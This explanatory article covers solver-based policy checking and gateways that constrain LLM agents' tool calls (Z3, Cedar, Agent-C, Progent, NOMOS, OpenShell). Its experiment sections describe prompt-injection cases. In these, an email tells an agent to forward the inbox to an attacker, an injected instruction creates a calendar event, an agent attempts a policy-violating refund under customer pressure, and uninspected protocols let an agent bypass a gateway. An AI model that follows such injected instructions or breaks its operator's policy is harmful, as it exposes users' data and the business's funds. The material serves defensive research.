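Removing irrelevant conditions can make a query faster and more stable. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya et al., 2024) attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of program-verification queries to irrelevant material. The AWS model of combined policies leaves out statements that can't apply to the principal, and Zelkova omits the resource test when the pattern is just `*`.

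Each simplification could accidentally change the policy's meaning. If Zelkova left out the exception for "abc" in its translation of `ab*bc`, it could report access that the policy doesn't allow. Torlak's proofs guard against such errors in Cedar's compiler.

Another approach is normalization, which rewrites equivalent queries into the same form before they reach the solver. Perfect normalization would remove all instability caused by reordering and renaming, but finding such a form is hard. *Sundance* (2026) reviews these methods and concludes that none fully removes the instability.

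### Running several solvers

Zelkova runs several solvers and takes the first answer, an approach called a portfolio. This helps when a query is hard for one solver but easy for another. However, Wilson, Noetzli and colleagues (2023) point out that a portfolio can't answer a query faster than the best solver in the group. They instead studied ways to divide a single query among several computers.

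A portfolio also takes work to maintain. AWS planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5, but the first version it tested timed out on some queries that CVC4 could solve. After a fix, CVC4 was still about twice as fast on many easy queries. AWS kept both, so it had to keep fixing bugs in the older solver. Every solver also has to be correct, because a wrong answer that arrives first becomes the portfolio's answer.

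All the solvers in a portfolio must also support the query. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that classifies a policy as public if it allows access from too many internet addresses. Counting addresses is hard to express in a form that every solver in Zelkova's portfolio accepts. Cedar's set operations would raise a similar problem in a portfolio of cvc5 and Z3.

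### Time limits and "unknown"

Even a portfolio needs a time limit. AWS used 30 seconds when it compared CVC4 and cvc5. A shorter limit reduces waiting, which matters most when the check runs as people save a policy, but it produces more "unknown" answers.

When Zelkova can't determine whether a storage folder is public, AWS treats the folder as public, and a security feature may then block access. This prevents a leak but can lock out legitimate users. If a new solver version times out on a query the old version solved, users could lose access even though nobody changed the policy. AWS gives the example of a smart lock that stops letting its owner into the house.

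An online shop can avoid this problem by analyzing its agent's policy before deployment. If a check on an edited policy returns "unknown", the agent can keep paying refunds under the old policy while the shop tries a longer time limit, another solver or a simpler rule.

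## Experiments in which Z3 checks an agent's tool calls

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built a gateway that runs Z3 on every tool call while the agent is working. They tested it on the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy on matters such as cancellations, rebookings and compensation. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer.

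### How the check works

Winston and colleagues wrote the policy's rules about tools in SMT-LIB. For each tool, an expert lists the variables the decision depends on and names one Boolean variable that represents permission. For a tool that cancels bookings, these could be the time of the booking and `cancellable`. Z3 does not check calls to tools that the policy always allows.

When the agent proposes a call, a second LLM, GPT-4o, reads the conversation and the call's arguments and extracts values for the listed variables. The gateway adds these values to the policy, along with the assertion that the permission variable is true. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", the call runs. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the gateway blocks the call and sends the agent an unsatisfiable core as an explanation. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before it has to go back to the customer.

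### Results

The researchers ran every task four times with the checker and four times without it, and looked at write calls, which change the airline's records. About half of these calls were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct write calls when the checker was on, so the checker prevented some useful work along with the invalid calls.

The agent completed slightly more tasks with the checker, and its results were more consistent. The benchmark measures consistency by the probability that several trials of the same task all succeed. If the agent solves a task in three of four trials, the task scores 75% for a single trial but zero for four trials, because one of the four failed. When the number of trials increased from one to four, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

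A rate of 29% seems high for a system that blocks violations. Part of the reason may be that Winston and colleagues appear to have compared the agent's calls with the ones the benchmark expected, and an unexpected call doesn't always break the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counted wrongful calls this way for an agent without a gateway on the same airline tasks. The agent made at least one in 54 of 100 runs, and in 9 of those runs its only mistake was to call the right tools with the wrong arguments. A policy checker can't catch an agent booking the wrong flight if the policy allows both flights. The benchmark also had inconsistencies, so *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) used a corrected version of the airline tasks.

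### Four attempts at translating the policy

Winston and colleagues first prompted an LLM to write the SMT-LIB code directly, using a framework called Proof of Thought. The code had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.

In the second attempt, they sent Z3's error messages back to the LLM so it could repair the code. The resulting code was valid, but it was only 50 to 60 lines long and lacked many essential rules. The error messages didn't reveal these omissions because Z3 reports syntax errors, and leaving out a rule doesn't cause one.

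The third attempt used a tool in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for LLM applications, that turns written policies into logical rules. The tool produced about 600 lines, which covered about 95% of the policy according to an LLM judge. However, many of the rules were loose enough to allow calls that the policy forbids.

The final version combined the AWS tool with custom instructions and manual corrections. The researchers added missing definitions, converted timestamps and simplified variables. They also ran the benchmark to find rules that were too loose, and repaired them. Because they tested the checker on the same tasks they had used to correct the policy, it might do worse on new ones.

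### Why an "if" rule is too weak

One of the loose rules covered cancellations within 24 hours of booking. In the translation, if a booking is less than 24 hours old, the customer can cancel it, but no rule prohibits canceling older bookings.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking made 30 hours ago. Z3 receives three statements:

```
if within24 then cancellable
not within24
cancellable
```

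All three can be true together. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so Z3 can set `cancellable` to true. It returns "satisfiable", and the gateway allows the cancellation. People usually take "you can cancel within 24 hours" to mean that you can't cancel later, but the formula has to include that restriction explicitly.

An equivalence fixes the problem:

```
cancellable = within24
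```

Now `cancellable` must be false for the 30-hour booking. This contradicts the third statement, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the gateway blocks the call.

The equivalence has to include every reason the policy allows a cancellation. If customers can also cancel when the airline cancels the flight, the rule becomes `cancellable = (within24 or airlineCancelled)`. Leaving out a reason would block legitimate cancellations. Cedar's formula for `allowed` is already an equivalence, because Cedar denies every request that no permit rule covers.

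### Permissive and strict tests

Winston and colleagues' gateway uses a permissive test, which allows a call unless the policy and the known facts rule it out. A strict test allows a call only if the policy and the facts guarantee permission. The strict test asserts `not cancellable` and allows the call only if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

This program runs both tests on the 30-hour booking with the original "if" rule:

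```python
from z3 import *

within24, cancellable = Bools('within24 cancellable')

s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(within24, cancellable))   # the policy
s.add(Not(within24))                    # booked 30 hours ago

print(s.check(cancellable))        # sat: permissive test allows
print(s.check(Not(cancellable)))   # sat: strict test blocks
```

The strict test gives the right answer even though the rule is loose. It also handles missing information more safely. If GPT-4o can't find the time of the booking, the permissive test lets Z3 assume that it was within 24 hours. The equivalence doesn't prevent this:

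| Age of booking | "If" rule, permissive | "If" rule, strict | Equivalence, permissive | Equivalence, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 30 hours | allow (wrong) | block | block | block |
| Not known | allow (unsafe) | block | allow (unsafe) | block |

The strict test can wrongly allow a call when rules conflict. Suppose that, under a second rule, customers can't cancel a flight that has departed. A customer who booked 10 hours ago then tries to cancel a departed flight. The first rule makes `cancellable` true and the second makes it false, so the policy and the facts contradict each other. Any query that includes them is unsatisfiable, so the strict test allows the call. A gateway can avoid this by running both tests and allowing a call only if the permissive test returns "satisfiable" and the strict test returns "unsatisfiable".

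AWS's service separates these cases when it checks an LLM's written answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the result is "VALID" if the rules prove a claim, "SATISFIABLE" if the claim is true in some scenarios and false in others, and "IMPOSSIBLE" if the facts or rules are contradictory. The same page advises users to write most rules in if-then form, which works well in a system that treats only "VALID" as proof. When the result is "SATISFIABLE", AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends that an application add the missing conditions to the answer or ask the user about them. Winston and colleagues ran rules from this tool with a permissive test, which probably made the loose rules more harmful.

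### Where the values come from

Even the strict test gives the wrong answer if the extracted values are wrong. If the customer with the 30-hour booking writes "I booked this morning", GPT-4o may set `within24` to true, and Z3 will then correctly prove that the policy allows the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* lists acting on a user's unverified claim as a typical failure of customer-service agents. An attacker could also plant a false value in any text that the extracting LLM reads. Winston and colleagues didn't report how often GPT-4o extracted a wrong value, so it's unclear how many of the remaining invalid calls resulted from extraction errors.

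AWS warns that the translation step in its service can introduce errors, although the solver step is sound. The service has several LLMs translate the same text and measures how often they agree. Disagreement can reveal ambiguous wording, but this check offers little protection against a lie, because all the LLMs read the same false statement.

A gateway can avoid the problem by getting the time of the booking from the airline's database. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a structured record of what an agent's tools have returned and checks the policy against that record. If a value is missing, the system can request more evidence or decline to act. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also grounds each call in trusted evidence before evaluating the policy, which is compiled Lean code.

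Some facts appear only in the conversation, such as why a customer is canceling or whether they agreed to a charge. The airline could show the customer a button to agree to the charge and have the gateway record the click directly. An LLM or a person must still interpret a reason given in free text.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also runs Z3 on each proposed call but takes its facts from the tools' own data. Developers supply small read-only functions, such as one that tests whether a refund goes to the original payment method. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt prohibited this, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the customer to a human.

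Agent-C's rules can also refer to earlier and later calls, such as a rule that the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. Z3 receives the history of calls and checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. This permissive test suits rules about the future. If the agent must eventually close every file it opens, opening a file is acceptable because the agent can still close it later. Z3 can't satisfy a rule by adding a login that didn't happen, because the formula fixes all past calls.

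The researchers used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the share in which it followed the policy and also completed the task:

| LLM | Tasks | Followed policy, without → with Agent-C | Also completed task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
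| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

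Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it blocks every call that breaks its formal rules. The score is weaker evidence that those rules match the written policy. Agent-C also relies on the LLM to record the customer's confirmation when a rule requires it. The LLM does this by calling a special tool, which it could call without having asked the customer.

Translating the policy was easier with Agent-C than in Winston and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules in Agent-C's small language, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B scored the same with them as with the handwritten rules.

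### When a gateway needs a solver

If the gateway has every value a rule needs, such as the two in `cancellable = (within24 or airlineCancelled)`, an ordinary program can compute the answer without a solver. Cedar evaluates whole policies this way in microseconds, whereas Kamath and colleagues allowed Z3 up to two minutes per check. With Qwen3-32B, tasks without an attack took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it, though the Agent-C figure includes the time the LLM spent replacing rejected calls.

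Other gateways for the airline tasks work without a solver. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes one that checks each write call against 16 deny rules and the current database. Yu and colleagues built another that also evaluates its rules directly, and it prevented most violations on these tasks.

Neither Winston and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues compared Z3 with a plain evaluator that ran the same rules on the same values. Kamath and colleagues did test AgentSpec, which enforces rules with an ordinary interpreter. Qwen3-32B agents under AgentSpec followed the policy in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks. But AgentSpec's rules couldn't refer to the tools' data, so its lower scores don't show that a solver was necessary. Much of the benefit in both studies may come from having a gateway, whether or not it uses a solver.

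A solver is more useful when some values are missing. If both the permissive and the strict test return "satisfiable", the decision depends on a missing value, and the gateway can look it up or ask for it. If only a few yes-or-no values are missing, though, a program could try every combination without a solver.

### Policies that change during a task

A solver can also help if the policy changes while the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses Z3 only for this purpose. It checks individual calls by ordinary evaluation, using JSON Schema, a standard format for describing valid data. An LLM writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. Z3 compares each update with the old policy. The update takes effect automatically if it allows no new calls, but otherwise it needs approval.

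In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. At first, the agent can only search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the LLM proposes to allow the tools for both. Z3 finds that this grants new permissions, so the update waits for approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, "alice", the LLM restricts Slack messages to that recipient, which needs no approval. One of the emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the LLM follows this instruction and proposes to allow sending email, Z3 detects the new permission.

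On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these tests the researchers had Progent approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so Z3's results never blocked anything. On AgentDojo, the LLM's initial policy alone cut the share of successful attacks to 2.5%.

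Other settings show more clearly what the Z3 check adds. Denying every expansion led to fewer successful attacks than approving them all. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs Z3 only before deployment, to avoid delays while the agent works. Its policies refer to a fixed list of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and each fact has a few possible values. A policy goes live only if Z3 proves that no combination of values violates the chosen safety properties. While the agent works, an LLM still supplies some of the facts, and it can choose the wrong value from the fixed options.

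Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, but task completion without an attack also fell, from 77% to 60%. With Qwen3.6-flash, the attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4% and task completion without an attack stayed at 67%. The experiments didn't include a version of ActGov without the Z3 check, so the check's contribution to these results is unknown.

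Two other systems also run their checks before the agent acts. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to find errors in automatically generated tests of whether agents follow a policy, and *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before the first tool call.

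## Experiments in which language models write policies and a checker tests them

LLMs can write policy code as well as translate it for a checker, but valid code can still have the wrong meaning. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example. A company lets its finance managers pay invoices during business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. An LLM might write the exception as a separate rule:

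```
permit (principal in Role::"financeManager",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"financeManager",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

Cedar's type checker accepts both rules, but together they let a manager in the office pay an invoice at midnight. The exception should remove only the need for approval, so the policy needs a single rule with the condition `context.businessHours && (resource.approved || context.corporateNetwork)`.

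Zhou and colleagues gave 375 requirements in English, each with a Cedar schema, to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 98% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of their meaning. The LLMs had one attempt at each requirement and never saw the checks. On average, their policies passed more than 70% of the checks for each requirement, so many of the wrong policies were partly right.

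### Floors, ceilings and repairs

Several research groups have tried to fix such mistakes with a loop. An LLM drafts a policy from English, and a checker validates the draft and tests it against stated properties. If a property fails, the checker sends a counterexample back to the LLM, which revises the draft.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for Cedar. The properties it checks are written as short Cedar policies, which are not themselves deployed. A floor describes requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling describes the most that it may allow. For the online shop, a floor could permit refunds of $1 to $100 on undisputed orders. A ceiling could limit refunds to undisputed orders and require each refund to be in that range or have an employee's approval. AutoCedar uses Cedar's symbolic compiler and cvc5 to check that the policy allows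 every request the floor allows, and that the ceiling allows every request the policy allows.

When a ceiling fails, AutoCedar prompts the LLM to tighten the policy and gives it an example of a request that the policy wrongly allows. When a floor fails, it prompts the LLM to loosen the policy. The LLM can't change the floors or ceilings. In a run on the requirements for a conference-reviewing system, the first draft of the policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. AutoCedar prompted the LLM to loosen the policy, and the second draft passed all 79 checks.

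AutoCedar can also build the floors and ceilings from English. An LLM proposes a schema, matches sentences to the actions they govern, and writes a Cedar condition for each sentence. A person or another LLM approves each piece, and an ordinary program combines them.

Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who shares an album. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track." The second rule could mean that the producer doesn't have to be in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The reviewer has to choose one reading before the LLM writes the policy.

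A mistake in the schema is harder to catch. If the schema gives users a "band member" role without linking each album to its band, members of one band can download another band's albums. All the later checks use the same schema, so they can't detect the problem.

### AutoCedar's results

Vatsa and colleagues first tested the loop on CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that each come with a schema and properties. They made 79 by changing Cedar's official examples and wrote the other 142 by hand. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both produced a passing policy for every task. GPT-5.5 needed an average of 1.7 attempts and cost 4 cents per task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed an average of 2.5 attempts and cost 2 cents per task.

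They also ran GPT-5.5 on 100 of the tasks with different kinds of help:

| Help for the LLM | Tasks solved | Average failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema and properties, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with Cedar's own error messages | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's repair messages | 100 | 0.00 |

When the models could see the properties, their failed drafts came much closer to passing, but they didn't solve more tasks. Most of the increase in solved tasks came from repeated attempts with feedback.

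Passing the checks doesn't prove that a policy matches the English requirement, so the researchers also prepared 200 requirements, each with a correct policy. A program compiled structured rules into Cedar to produce the correct policies, and an LLM rewrote the same rules in English to produce the requirements. GPT-6-Luna then received the requirements and the schema. Its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases with AutoCedar and in 132 when it wrote the policy directly.

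In the other 22 cases, three AutoCedar runs didn't finish and 19 produced a wrong policy. All 19 passed AutoCedar's checks because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of them, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. These errors are more dangerous because they grant unintended access.

AutoCedar also wrote schemas and policies from real requirements documents for course registration, conference reviewing and patient records. Vatsa and colleagues tested the policies on 316 requests. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 correctly, compared with 109 for policies generated directly by the same LLM. The requests not decided correctly include those that a schema couldn't express. Much of the difference came from the patient records, where the directly generated schema could express 189 requests but the policy decided only 51 correctly.

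AutoCedar also generated the properties in Zhou and colleagues' test, so some of the policies that failed there may have been correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic checking can't show whether the properties match the English, and they reviewed only a sample. They also trained a much smaller LLM, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 5,400 examples from the same source, and its policies passed every check for 47% of the requirements. Part of its advantage over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may come from learning how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous English.

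### The missing specification

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, argue that this difficulty, which they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox", is fundamental. A checker can guarantee that a policy is correct only by comparing it with a precise specification. If the user has a complete specification, an ordinary program can compile it into a policy, so no LLM is needed. The LLM is needed when the user has only a plain-English description, but then there is nothing precise to check its interpretation against.

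AutoCedar's design supports the first half of this argument. When AutoCedar builds the floors and ceilings itself, joining the floors gives a policy that passes every check. The LLM still has to search for a policy on some CedarBench tasks, where a property may require only that the policy allow at least one request from a group. In other cases, the LLM contributes most by helping to write the specification.

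Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also tested whether LLMs can preserve a policy's exact meaning. They gave each LLM 580 AWS policies and asked it to describe each one in enough detail for someone to rebuild it. The same LLM then rebuilt the policy from the description in a new conversation. The researchers used a solver to compare the rebuilt policy with the original, as Cedar's comparison tool does.

The best LLM without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy 45.8% of the time. The best reasoning LLM, Grok 3, reached 93.7%, but another reasoning LLM reached only 36%. The reasoning LLMs' descriptions of their rebuilt policies scored between 91% and 96% on similarity to the originals, so a person who compared only the descriptions could miss a change in access. These LLMs are now more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

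In an earlier experiment, the wording of the request made a large difference to the policies GPT-4 wrote. For *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), a software engineer described 47 policies in loose English. From these descriptions, GPT-4 mostly produced policies that were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each allowed something the other denied. Its policies were mostly more precise when the engineer used a structured form such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/". However, writing every rule in that form is already most of the work of writing the policy.

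The label "incomparable" doesn't measure how much two policies differ, so a policy that exposes one extra file could get the same label as one that exposes a whole folder. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers describe measuring the difference by counting the requests that one policy allows and the other denies. There are infinitely many possible strings, so the count needs a limit on their length.

### Stating only a few properties

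A user can state some requirements precisely without specifying the whole policy. For example, a shop can write the rule that its agent never refunds a disputed order in one line, then check a policy of any length against it. Proving that the policy obeys this rule is useful even if nobody has specified what else the policy should do.

Stated properties can also help the LLM write the policy. Zhou and colleagues created requirements for an imaginary organization and gave them to a version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained on Cedar. The LLM solved 7.8% of the tasks when given only the English requirements and the schema, and 58.2% when also given the properties. After training on worked examples for 1,024 of the organization's other requirements, it solved 95% without seeing the properties.

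Some systems check only properties that apply to any policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate agents' instructions into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the drafts for syntax errors, type errors, conflicting rules and rules with no effect, and another LLM judged whether the drafts matched the instructions. Vatsa and colleagues say that AWS's AgentCore, which can also translate English into Cedar, likewise checks only such properties.

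Mondl and colleagues tested their system on a written policy of 88 rules for medical agents. They took recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary tasks and replayed them through the Cedar policy the system produced. The policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They interpret this as a sign that the policy covers more of the written rules than earlier handwritten checks did, but they didn't measure how much legitimate work the policy blocked. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent could do both and try again, which a replay can't show. Adding a floor that describes a properly confirmed change would test whether the policy allows such a change.

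### Showing counterexamples to a person

People can often judge a specific request even if they can't write a formal rule. A finance director who has never seen Cedar could say whether a manager in the office should be allowed to pay an invoice at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that counterexamples give an LLM useful information. When their trained Qwen3.5-9B was given the failed checks along with the counterexamples, its success rate rose from 43% to 64%. Reporting only that the policy had failed raised the rate by 2 points.

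A checker can find a counterexample only if it has something to compare the policy with. A team that hasn't stated the properties its policy should have could ask an LLM to write two drafts of the policy, then use a solver to find a request that the drafts treat differently. A person would then decide which draft is right. This method can't find a mistake that both drafts share.

When two policies differ widely, a single request can also give a poor picture of the difference. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers therefore built a program that summarizes all the resources a policy allows access to, or all those that only one of two policies allows access to. In one example, a musician's policy contains an exception inside a deny rule, and the summary is `(mp3s/A1/.*\.mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*\.txt)`, which matches MP3 files in one folder and text files in another.

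The program builds an exact regular expression, which is usually too long to read. It gives strings that match this expression to an LLM, which proposes a shorter one. The program scores the shorter expression by counting the strings of up to 100 characters that match both expressions and dividing by the number that match at least one. A score of 1 means the two match the same strings within that limit. The shorter expressions averaged 0.89 on 41 policies. When the LLM received 1,000 solutions from Z3 instead, the average was 0.32, perhaps because these were less varied.

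That study didn't test whether people understood the summaries. Vatsa and colleagues asked 14 people to compare excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones while considering specific requests. The participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The researchers haven't yet tested how well people reviewing AutoCedar's work catch wrong floors and ceilings.

### Checks without a solver

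NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system for airline and retail agents, finds many mistakes without a solver. Its LLM chooses from a fixed list of named conditions, such as "the user has not authenticated", and specifies which tools each condition should block, instead of writing policy code. People prepare the list, along with two tables that list the tools that can change each condition and the arguments it reads. The checks then only have to compare names in the rules, the tables and the tool schema.

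The researchers had the LLM translate each policy five times, which gave 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. The checks repaired or rejected 29 and 7 of them:

| Fault | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
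| Applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few translations, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A more capable LLM made some of the same mistakes.

A solver is necessary when a fault depends on the values inside the conditions. A program that compares names treats "amount at most 100" and "amount over 500" as two labels, so it can't detect that no refund satisfies both, that a broad forbid rule cancels a narrower permit rule, or that an edit allows refunds the old policy blocked. NOMOS needs such checks less because each of its rules uses a single named condition, and people write the code that evaluates it.

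A solver can also miss faults that NOMOS catches, such as the rule that blocked the authentication tools until the user had authenticated. If a Cedar policy contained that rule, the solver could still find requests that the policy allows by assuming that the user has authenticated, even though no conversation can reach that state. NOMOS detects the problem from its table of which tools change each condition. However, it checks rules one at a time, so it misses a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool that the other requires.

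Neither method can detect that a working rule differs in meaning from the English policy unless someone states what the rule should do. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS's LLM turned this into a rule that passed all the name checks but blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

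Yu and colleagues found this mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gateway. In the conversations that ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Such a replay needs no formal specification, but it mainly reveals rules that block too much. Another NOMOS rule was too loose. The written policy let an agent create only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, the agent also followed an injected instruction to create a calendar event.

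## Solver checks in products that guard agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore checks tool calls at a gateway and analyzes each new Cedar policy before it takes effect. An agent can bypass a gateway if it has another route to the payment system. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents, addresses this by controlling the agent's whole environment, and it uses Z3 to analyze the permissions it enforces.

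### How OpenShell controls an agent

OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent and any program it starts can use. Network traffic leaves the sandbox through a supervisor, a separate program that checks each request against the policy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, real credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, stay outside the sandbox, and the supervisor adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks. The supervisor is therefore a gateway in the usual sense, although NVIDIA uses the name "Gateway" for a different component, which manages the policies of many sandboxes.

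A network rule specifies a program, a server and what the program may do there. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* gives an example that lets GitHub's command-line program update some documentation:

```
program:  /usr/bin/gh
server:   api.github.com, port 443
method:   PUT
path:     /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/**
```

The method is the kind of web request. GET reads data and PUT writes it. The two stars cover everything in the `docs` folder.

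The supervisor can enforce rules on a request's method and path only if it can read the request. Some programs use protocols it can't inspect, and for those it can only allow or block the whole connection. A policy that looks read-only can therefore still let the agent write.

### Two questions about a sandbox

Z3 can find such cases by combining the policy with facts about the programs and credentials in the sandbox. In April 2026, Alexander Watson, an OpenShell developer whose GitHub account is zredlined, proposed a tool for this in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026). The tool, called the policy prover, translates the policy's rules, the permissions of the attached credentials and a registry of what each program can do into true-or-false constraints. It then checks whether data can leave the sandbox through traffic that the supervisor doesn't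 inspect, and whether the agent can write where the policy's author intended it only to read.

A simplified version of the second check asks Z3 to satisfy four conditions at once:

```
    the policy lets the program connect to the server
and the program can write to the server
and the credential permits writing
and the supervisor can't inspect the program's requests
```

Suppose a team wants its agent to read a code repository but not change it. The policy allows only GET requests to the repository's web interface, but it also lets a second program connect to the same service over a protocol that the supervisor can't inspect. If that program can upload changes and the token permits uploads, all four conditions hold. Z3 returns "satisfiable" and the prover reports the problem. The team could fix it by replacing the token with a read-only one, which would make the third condition false.

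The first check covers less than its name suggests because it skips servers where the supervisor inspects the traffic, even though a request the policy allows can also carry private data. A clean result means the prover found no way for data to leave without inspection.

Teams can also record a risk as accepted, so that the prover stops reporting it. The prover matches accepted risks by question and server, so accepting one problem could hide a later problem of the same kind on the same server.

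### What the registry leaves out

In April, the registry described nine programs, including the version-control program git and the download tool curl, and one web interface, GitHub's. The second condition in the example above depends on this registry. If a program's entry omits its ability to upload files, the condition is false, Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the prover reports nothing. Z3's answer is correct for the program as described, but the real program can still upload files.

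The solver cannot detect such an omission. A developer could make the prover assume that a program without an entry can do anything. This would be sound for missing programs, but it would produce more false alarms, and it wouldn't help when an entry exists but is incomplete. Entries also go out of date when a new version of a program adds a feature. The registry includes node, which runs JavaScript programs. An agent can write such a program itself, so an accurate entry for node has to cover anything a JavaScript program could do with the same access.

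The sandbox's other controls still apply when the registry is wrong. If the policy doesn't let a program reach a server, the supervisor blocks the connection whatever the registry contains. The danger is that a team sees a clean result and grants access it would otherwise have refused.

The roadmap zredlined published in April listed further parts of an agent's environment to add, including the permissions of chat services such as Slack, tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and data flows between sandboxes. These data flows matter because two sandboxes that are each safe alone can still leak private data if one passes it to the other, which sends it out.

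### When a blocked agent asks for more access

It is hard to predict every server an agent will need for a long task, so OpenShell has an optional feature that lets the agent request a new rule. When the supervisor blocks a request that it can inspect, it returns a structured message with the program, server, method and path. The agent uses these details to draft a narrow rule and waits for a decision. If a reviewer rejects the rule, OpenShell sends the agent the reason, for example that the rule should cover only the `docs` folder. If the rule is approved, it takes effect without a sandbox restart, and the agent can retry the blocked request.

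At first, a developer had to review every request. In May 2026, zredlined's *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026) proposed using the prover to approve some of them automatically. The prover analyzes the policy before and after the proposed change, including any access that comes with the attached services. It then looks for new findings in four categories:

| Finding | What the change adds |
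|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | access to special network addresses where cloud platforms often supply credentials |
| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | access to a server with an available credential, for a program whose traffic the supervisor can't inspect |
| `credential_reach_expansion` | access with a credential to a server and port that the program couldn't reach before |
| `capability_expansion` | a new method on a server that the program could already reach with a credential |

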